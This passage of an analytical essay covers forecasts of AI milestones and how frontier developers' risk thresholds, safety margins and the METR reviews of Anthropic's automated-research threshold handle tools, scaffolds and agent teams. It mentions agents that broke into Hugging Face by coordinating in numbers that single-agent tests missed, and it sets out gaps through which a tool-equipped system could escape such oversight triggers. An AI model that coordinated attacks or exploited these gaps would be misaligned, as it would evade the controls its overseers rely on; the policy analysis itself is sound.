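The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone tied more closely to a particular effect. Its "automated coder" is an AI that can replace an AI company's human coders, and any mixture of models and tools that could do this would qualify. Lee reports that when the group updated its forecasts in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, expected an automated coder in 2028. In Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published in late November, Kokotajlo gave slightly better than even odds that AI companies would fully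 automate AI research, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

The choice of coding as a milestone reflects a theory about how AI will overcome its other weaknesses. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to speed up progress so much that these weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something, will disappear soon afterwards. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who took the other side in the interview, doubts that better software can produce such a leap without more computers. His median date for full automation is 2040. Even if the two agreed on when a company had automated all its coding, they could still disagree by a decade about what would follow.

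The following table gives a natural reading of each definition.

| Milestone | Do software tools count? | Do separate specialised systems count? | Does human help count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Probably | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Levels of AGI | Yes | Yes, if they work as one system | Unclear |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, within the scaffold | Yes, within the scaffold | No |
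| Automated coder | Yes | Yes | No |

Hardly any of these definitions gives credit for human help, though it is often how a machine first becomes useful.

### Hofstadter's chess player

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

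Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter had expected this milestone to require general intelligence, but fast search was enough. Programs that could discuss poetry fluently, which Deep Blue could not, appeared some 25 years later and were mediocre at chess. A forecaster who used Hofstadter's reasoning to date the milestone would have predicted it far too late. If they kept that reasoning after Deep Blue won, they would have concluded that general intelligence had arrived and expected enormous effects, but little changed outside chess.

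The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular partly as a reaction to Deep Blue and the narrowing of the field. The new name was meant to bring back the original goal of broadly capable machines. It also gave forecasters a milestone that a chess engine couldn't reach, but nobody could define that milestone precisely.

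### The mathematics forecasts

Forecast dates for mathematics were off by far more. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Many of the surveyed researchers may have thought the same, though we can't tell from the survey. Search on an enormous scale closed much of the gap, as it did in chess, but unlike Deep Blue, the models also became very good at the subject.

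Todd compared forecasts with outcomes over the eighteen months to October 2026. Almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Forecasts of AI's economic effects had a more mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then, and Todd found none.

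Forecasts placed AI abilities too late, in one case by decades, but were about right on the broadest economic effects. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics and inferred an economic upheaval would have predicted the economy less accurately than one who knew nothing about mathematics. Revenue is a fairer test of whether abilities have effects at all, and it grew faster than expected.

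### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts show how much can depend on whether an ability has a substitute. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that models' inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle to their use in most offices. If AI progress stopped that day, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go. He named the dates at which he would accept an even bet:

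- By 2028, AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- By 2032, AI could learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person. A video editor, for example, would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

Kokotajlo replied that their only serious disagreement was about learning, which he expected AI to manage by the end of 2028. In *AI 2027*, developers start with a crude substitute. They train the model again on new data every week, then every day, including more and more data from real jobs. Better methods replace this within months, because by then AI is doing much of the research. Ryan Greenblatt likewise expected developers to make up for slow learning with tricks, such as using huge numbers of practice tasks and training one model on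 experience that every copy could then use. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would solve the problem of learning while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgements. He argued that developers could build a substitute for any one of these judgements, but building one for each would be prohibitively expensive, and people can make the judgements without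 them.

By 13 November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because models had advanced so quickly on tasks where a computer could check their work.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still thought the models were worse than people at almost everything, and that their weakness at learning limited their productivity. GPT-6 could solve a Millennium problem, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". But he no longer believed that this weakness would also block AI research. A machine that is only good at finding working methods is more useful to AI companies, which mostly want a method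 that works, than to mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true. If such machines improve AI in general, the improved AI may learn well enough to edit video. AI research could then produce the learning ability that most jobs require without needing that ability first.

One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't game. Patel replied that researchers already have good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He added that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for many other tasks. His answer is strong for abilities that improve together, but less convincing for the video editor, because nobody has a way to measure the employer's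 taste.

Patel ended up close to the position Kokotajlo had put to him seventeen months earlier. That does not prove either of them right, because no AI had automated AI research by the end of November 2026 and neither of Patel's 2025 bets had reached its date. The December argument could still turn out to be better if automated researchers improve everything that has a score but make little progress on learning.

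### Is AGI a useful milestone?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of ability will bring sudden effects, so forecasters gain little by predicting when AI will reach a given level. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. AGI would have neither property. Companies would still have to build products around it, train staff, reorganise their work and wait for laws to change. Such changes took decades with electricity and computing.

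They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A system's capability comes from its developers, but its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. An announcement that AGI had arrived would therefore give a business or government nothing definite to act on.

OpenAI came close to making such an announcement in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). The company did not officially declare that it had built AGI, and the economy carried on much as before. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it is a weak test because it also fits the view that Astra was not AGI.

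The strongest disagreement is over why adoption is slow. Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for models that "lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". He borrowed an argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. An AI that could learn like a person would be even easier to bring into a company, since it could read all the company's files in minutes. If this is right, slow adoption is evidence that AI lacks an important ability, and an AI that gained it would mark a very informative milestone.

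The telephone history suggests how both could be right. AT&T needed decades because it had to adapt its operations to the switch, whereas a new employee does most of the adapting. Systems that rely on substitutes resemble the switch, since someone has to organise the notes, arrange the checks and decide when to call a person. The effects of substitutes may therefore start earlier but spread more slowly than those of the ability itself. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's guess of decades would be reasonable for today's agents but not for a machine that learns on the job.

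Abilities give earlier warning than effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They allow that AI might come to improve itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. But they note that definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because AGI could arrive without unlimited self-improvement, or the reverse. This is a good argument against using AGI as a milestone, but it does not rule out narrower milestones, such as the automated coder, which forecasters choose because they are steps toward a particular effect.

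### An early effect and an empty milestone

An effect that arrives before its milestone and a milestone that arrives without its effect are separate errors. Both are easier to see if the forecaster separates the futures in which the milestone M happens by a given date from those in which it does not. The chance of the effect E is

> P(E) = P(M) × P(E if M) + P(not M) × P(E if not M).

Treating the two dates as one means assuming that P(E if M) is 1 and P(E if not M) is 0. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that by 2030 AI can learn an office job as well as a person can. If it can, there is a 50% chance that AI does a fifth of today's office work by then, since firms will have had little time to adopt it. If it can't, there is still a 20% chance that AI does that much with the help of notes, frequent retraining and human checkers. The chance of the effect is then 0.3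 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 29%.

This 29% is almost exactly the chance of the milestone, so a forecaster who confused the two would get nearly the right number, but only because the errors cancel out. Nearly half of the 29% comes from futures in which AI never learns the job as a person would. The forecaster would therefore overreact to news. If a company demonstrated such learning tomorrow, they would raise their forecast to 100%, when it should rise to about 50%. If the whole approach failed, they would lower it to zero, when it should fall to 20%.

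The wording of a milestone affects which error is more likely. A strict condition such as "unaided" makes P(E if not M) larger, because it excludes systems that could produce the effect with a little human help. A test that a specialised program can pass makes P(E if M) smaller, as happened with chess. Forecasting sites could ask for both probabilities alongside the date. If the two are nearly equal, as they would have been in 1997 for a chess victory and the automation of office work, reaching the milestone is little reason to change the forecast of the effect.

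## How risk thresholds treat substitutes

Naming the wrong ability in a forecast leads to a wrong date, but in a developer's safety rule it can leave a dangerous system without extra safeguards, because the system produces the effect by a route the rule does not cover. At least one developer has included substitutes in its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

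### Four kinds of trigger

Every risk threshold needs a trigger, a measurement that shows whether an AI system has crossed it. Existing rules use a model's training compute, the abilities it shows in tests, the uplift it gives to people, or a measured outcome, such as faster research. A threshold based on a measured outcome is an outcome threshold.

Training compute is the easiest to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes any further training by the developer. Neither total changes when someone gives the model a browser. Toolformer, which used tools to beat a model 26 times its size on some questions, would still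 have counted as the smaller model. The totals also leave out the computing a system uses while it works, so a team of 10,000 agents counts the same as one. Both laws use compute only to decide which models need closer attention. That is a reasonable use of a crude measure, but a small model with good tools can escape attention altogether.

An ability trigger covers the tools that testers attach to the model, but misses tools that people invent later. It may also exclude human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, one way to reach the Critical level is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. A system that needed five minutes of expert advice a day would not strictly qualify, even though it would do almost the same harm. The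 High level would probably cover it, because that level applies to models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

Uplift triggers cover what a person and a model can do together, but miss systems that need no person. They also require a baseline, since uplift is a comparison. OpenAI compares beginners who have the model with beginners who have the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small steps from going unnoticed. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a beginner 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but the tenth model makes the beginner about six times (1.2¹⁰) as likely to succeed as at the start.

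Anthropic's threshold for replacing experts is also an uplift trigger. It is met if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work on new chemical and biological weapons that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is close to a full definition of a functional substitute, because it specifies the effect, the people involved and the expertise they no longer need. The model could meet the threshold by having the specialist's understanding or by relying on retrieval and repeated checking. The drawback of this breadth is that nobody can safely test for the effect directly, so the evidence has to be indirect.

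A threshold defined by an outcome covers every route to that outcome, including those nobody has thought of. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applies once people have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from its historical rate. It applies whether the acceleration came from one brilliant model or from thousands of mediocre agents with good tools. But this kind of threshold can only be met after the outcome has happened, and someone has to show that AI caused it.

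### What the rules require of tests

Company policies came before the laws and served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The EU added a code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show they comply with the Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

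| | Tools and scaffolds in tests | Several cooperating models | Human users | If surroundings improve after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The best available | No specific rule, but major new agent systems need testing | Deeper tests may include laboratory studies | Watches for new techniques and reassesses as needed |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" ones | No specific rule | Thresholds measure uplift, with no set type of trial | Monitoring after release, and a full assessment of much-improved versions |
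| Anthropic | No specific rule | No specific rule | Thresholds describe people using the model, with no set type of trial | A new report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months |
| EU code | Must at least match expected use and likely attackers | Counts as a source of risk to consider | Uplift studies are one accepted method | The developer must update its assessment if the change undermines it |
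| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |

The American laws mostly require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer could probably comply with California's SB 53 while testing its model without any tools, as long as its framework described that approach. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could become more dangerous when someone modified it, gave it more computing power or combined it with other software. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

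Developers can still make many mistakes under a general duty to test thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, though it saw little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on accountability in twelve company policies but on elicitation in only seven.

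Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most demanding rule. Its testers use the model's highest settings, the best scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. They treat each round of results as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. Google DeepMind similarly tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. Anthropic has moved from fixed procedures to a published argument about risk. This avoids tying testers to outdated methods, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a test was inadequate.

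Groups of agents get the least attention. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had not placed at the Critical level. They did not run on Astra, which OpenAI later designated as its first model at that level. The ratings may still have been right, because the High level already covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. But tests of one agent at a time could not have shown that hundreds would find a way to exchange messages and act together.

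A network of agents from several companies raises a harder problem, since each company's policy covers only its own models. Tomašev and colleagues point out that general ability might appear in such a network suddenly, when someone introduces better software for distributing the work, or grow so gradually that no threshold marks its arrival. In the gradual case, they suggest developers may need to monitor how fast the network's joint abilities grow, as well as whether those abilities have passed a fixed level.

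A model's tools and other surroundings can improve while the model stays the same, so a rule that requires retests only when the model changes will miss some of the danger. Anthropic's review schedule reduces this problem because an old model with new tools comes up for review within six months, even if nobody has noticed the change. Anthropic also has a threshold that depends partly on how people use AI. It applies to systems with a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge once people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access.

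### An alarm at one fifth of the dangerous level

Frequent retests still leave gaps, and a safety margin is meant to cover them. Suppose a plain model, without tools, would become dangerous at a training compute of D. Suppose also that improvements in tools and scaffolds before the next test could be worth up to g times as much training compute. To be safe, the alarm has to sound at

> D / g.

If D is 10²⁷ operations and g is 5, the alarm threshold must be 2 × 10²⁶ operations, one fifth of the dangerous level. A model just above that threshold is harmless when tested, but additions worth a fivefold increase in training compute would make it perform like a plain model trained with 10²⁷ operations. Five is a modest value for g, because most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were worth more than that on the tasks they helped with.

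Developers may also train the model further between tests. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements. If a model's effective compute grew fourfold while its tools improved fivefold, the combined gain would be twentyfold, and the alarm would have to sound at 5 × 10²⁵. The sixfold buffer in the original 2023 policy would have covered either change alone, but not both.

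Nobody knows how improvements combine. Two that each give a fivefold gain might give a 25-fold gain together, or only a fivefold gain if the second repeats what the first already does. Eli and Joel, who studied the question for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, call this an important uncertainty and conclude that current data are too poor to forecast the gains well.

Testing with good tools and scaffolds accounts for part of the margin. If the tools and scaffolds of the next few years will be worth a factor of 15 in all, and the testers' own already supply a factor of five, a factor of three remains. In the ARC Evals experiment with GPT-4, extra work on scaffolds added little once OpenAI had trained the model well, which is some evidence that the remainder can be small. But the tasks were not dangerous, and the researchers thought further gains were possible.

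Testers measure scores, so they have to convert the margin into a score. If 80% on some test would indicate danger, and a fivefold increase in compute usually adds 25 points, the warning threshold should be 55%. But if scores tend to jump suddenly, a result below 55% gives false reassurance. Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its sixfold buffer. It had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and found that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

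Google DeepMind has kept the margin but has not published a number for it. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it can move these thresholds or test more often. This is more flexible than a fixed factor of five or six, but outsiders cannot check whether the margin is wide enough.

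Wide margins are expensive because the developer has to pay for stronger safeguards earlier. At the pace of progress that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an alarm set at one fifth of the dangerous level would go off about eight months before a model without the improvement became dangerous. The developer would have to maintain the safeguards throughout that time, possibly for a model that never receives the improvement.

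### Models whose weights anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. Once the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, other people can train the model further, remove its safeguards and connect it to any tool, and nobody can recall the copies.

The margin for a released model therefore has to cover years of improvements by other people. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools and further training double a model's effective compute every year. In the six months between two tests, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.4, so a developer that keeps the weights could set the alarm at about 70% of the dangerous level. In three years it grows eightfold, so the alarm for a released model would have to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level.

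In its framework, OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and gives further training by testers as an example of how to prepare for it. Google DeepMind recognises that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards, but allows it if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

It is reasonable to argue that long margins exaggerate the danger. By the time outsiders have equipped a three-year-old model to do something harmful, newer models will probably do it more easily, so the old one adds little risk. Both companies consider the availability of comparable models when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. The argument holds if the newer models are also free to download, but if their developers guard them well, a newly equipped old model may be the easiest one left to misuse.

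### Research speed as an early and a late sign

For AI research, all three companies combine an ability with an outcome. OpenAI's wording is the clearest. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement by either of two signs:

- The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist.
- The "lagging indicator" is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for example in four weeks. The company must be able to sustain this pace for several months.

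Because either is enough, a company that reached this pace with ordinary agents, good tools and human supervisors would cross the threshold without a superhuman scientist. But it would cross late. If "several months" means three, it would by then have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

The High level below this is defined by uplift. A model reaches it when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This level gives an earlier warning, and a model can reach it with human help.

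Google DeepMind requires less security at its outcome threshold, a substantial acceleration of AI progress, than at its ability threshold, where a model can fully automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. It gives the outcome threshold a lower security level because it expects the acceleration to come "from systems of models integrated with workflows". Someone who stole the weights would not get the rest of the system. This is a sensible way to account for substitutes, because safeguards should protect whatever produces the effect, and that may be more than the weights.

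The arrangement also suggests that research could accelerate before a model can replace a whole team. If so, OpenAI's lagging indicator, the acceleration, might appear before its leading one, the superhuman scientist. OpenAI's rule would still work because either indicator is enough, but anyone relying on the superhuman scientist as an early warning would get no warning before research accelerated.

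Anthropic's threshold has the same two parts with different numbers. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of about 9², or 81. Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

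### Early warning against wide coverage

Ability triggers are the only practical choice where a single harmful event could be catastrophic, because an outcome trigger would tighten the rules only after the harm, such as an epidemic, had begun. OpenAI's main list of dangerous capabilities is limited to those whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, at a time when an outcome trigger would have had no harm to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, for the model "with the right tools and access", and the company released it two days later with stronger protections.

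OpenAI also had some margin for error in its tests because it acted when it could not rule out the danger. But this is a favourable example, because the dangerous ability was already in the framework and testers could measure it directly.

The case against ability triggers is that AI may cause the effect without having the named ability. By Amdahl's law, AI that did nine tenths of the work of AI research almost instantly could make the research nearly ten times as fast. People would still do the remaining tenth, so the AI would not meet a threshold that required full automation. Supporters of ability triggers can reply that the list of abilities should be improved by setting lower levels and testing models together with people, tools and other agents. That works for routes to the effect that its writers can foresee, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because such tests take far longer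 than giving a model a set of questions.

An outcome trigger needs no such list, and a developer cannot avoid it by reaching the same outcome another way. A tenfold speedup in research counts whatever the model can do alone. The companies use outcome triggers only for AI research, where they suit the purpose unusually well. Faster research would come before any disaster, as a warning that dangerous abilities may soon arrive faster than people can prepare for them, so even a late measurement of it can be early enough to help.

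Attribution is the harder problem, because a company's progress might double in a year when it also bought far more computers and hired many more researchers. Anthropic therefore asks only whether it is plausible that automation was substantially responsible. Requiring proof would delay the safeguards until someone had ruled out every other explanation. The weaker standard is safer, but it still relies on a company to judge itself, even though the judgement could require it to spend more on security.

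Other changes can also hide the effect of AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubled researchers' effectiveness and kept the pace constant. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has made clear that this would not count toward its outcome trigger. Anthropic reasons that if the two effects keep cancelling out, the trend will probably continue unchanged. That is fair as long as the shortage lasts, but if it ended, the pace of progress would double at once, with no warning from the trigger. Estimating how fast research would have gone without AI would give that warning, but it is much harder than measuring the pace itself.

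Even the pace of AI progress is hard to define, because it has no agreed unit. A developer could choose a measure that rises slowly, perhaps without meaning to avoid the rule. Anthropic concedes that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording twice between April and July 2026.

Using two triggers, either of which is enough, reduces the chance of missing a dangerous system but causes more false alarms. Suppose an ability test would identify 70% of dangerous systems and an outcome test 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring either test to be positive would identify 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88%, while requiring both would identify only 42%. If each test also gave a false alarm for 10% of safe systems, the first rule would give one for 19% of them and the second for 1%. Using "or" in the research thresholds therefore means accepting needless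 safeguards more often to miss fewer dangerous systems. That choice is easier to defend if a company can reverse its first response to an alarm, such as tighter security or a short pause.

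## AI research as a test: faster progress without a fully automated researcher

A company cannot tell how well an outcome trigger works until the outcome is near. Anthropic neared that point in 2026. Its models could not yet replace a research team, but METR estimated that the company was improving them about twice as fast as before. Anthropic issued two risk reports that year, and METR reviewed what both said about automated research. Together, the reports and reviews are an unusually full record of who noticed the change and when.

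### Twice the fastest earlier rate

Half of Anthropic's research threshold concerns an ability, replacing all its researchers at an acceptable cost, and half concerns an outcome, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, summarises the outcome half as it stood from July 2026. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

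- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which makes it harder to cross because Anthropic cannot count a recovery from a slow year as acceleration. The word "expects" makes it easier, since Anthropic can act on an internal forecast before the results are in.

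### Sixteen answers in February

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 dealt mainly with whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic argued that the model was not close to doing so, that AI research was a good early proxy for other sciences, and that the risk from automated research was therefore low. Its autonomy tests could no longer support this argument, because the models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

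In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence weak. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so people who thought the chance was 1% and people who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer. Staff read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule the danger in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. Four settled on the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

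Anthropic's survey asked about replacing researchers, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. Suppose AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people decided what to investigate. The people would supply the one ability the AI systems lacked, much as Waymo's helpers do for its cars. Progress might be several times faster even though no system had replaced the researchers. A better survey on the same question would not have measured this speedup, so it would not have fixed the argument.

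METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on the model having been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous science. Such a track record is good evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a company starts using a new model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, covered events up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software. A cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating because its best tests could no longer measure improvement.

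This time Anthropic also addressed the outcome, describing the speed-up from AI in the published version as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was compatible with the private one, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the speed-up was well below two.

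Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have caught this earlier. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a larger project of its own and published the result on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

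### How much of the research AI was doing

Over the same months Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their researchers used AI.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day | 2021–2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude's choice of the next research step matched a person's judgement at difficult points | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |
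| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | Over 26% in August 2026 |
| Daily use of coding agents by the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers | About $1,000 in early summer 2026 | Over $7,000 by the end of August 2026 |

The last two rows come from posts the companies published in September, which Patel cites as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes the experiment on research steps. These figures show rapid change, but none measures progress. OpenAI's figure measures spending on agents, which can rise sevenfold without researchers learning seven times as much.

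The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, is the closest measure of automation, and it is too small to explain a doubling in speed. If that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would have been 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Most of any doubling would have to come from the other three quarters of the work, where people were in charge and used AI to work faster.

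Code output gives a higher estimate. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from the eightfold rise in output that Anthropic's researchers were getting more than twice as much done. This assumes each line was as good and as concise as before, which is a strong assumption for agent-written code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's larger project aimed to measure the pace of progress itself. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the records as benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on AI use. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to do so.

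The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this score since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

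Including models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its large Mythos model and otherwise carried on as before. The later internal models make that harder to believe. An outsider who followed only product launches would therefore have had a weaker case for acceleration.

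When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 is too high.

### Four fifths of the acceleration

Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI therefore made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. These values would not meet a threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself. Anthropic's wording is looser, so the whole acceleration counts if AI is plausibly the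 cause.

METR reached the 80% figure by judgement. It could confidently rule out one other explanation, because Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, but had mattered less since. It also drew on internal measurements and on what researchers told it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

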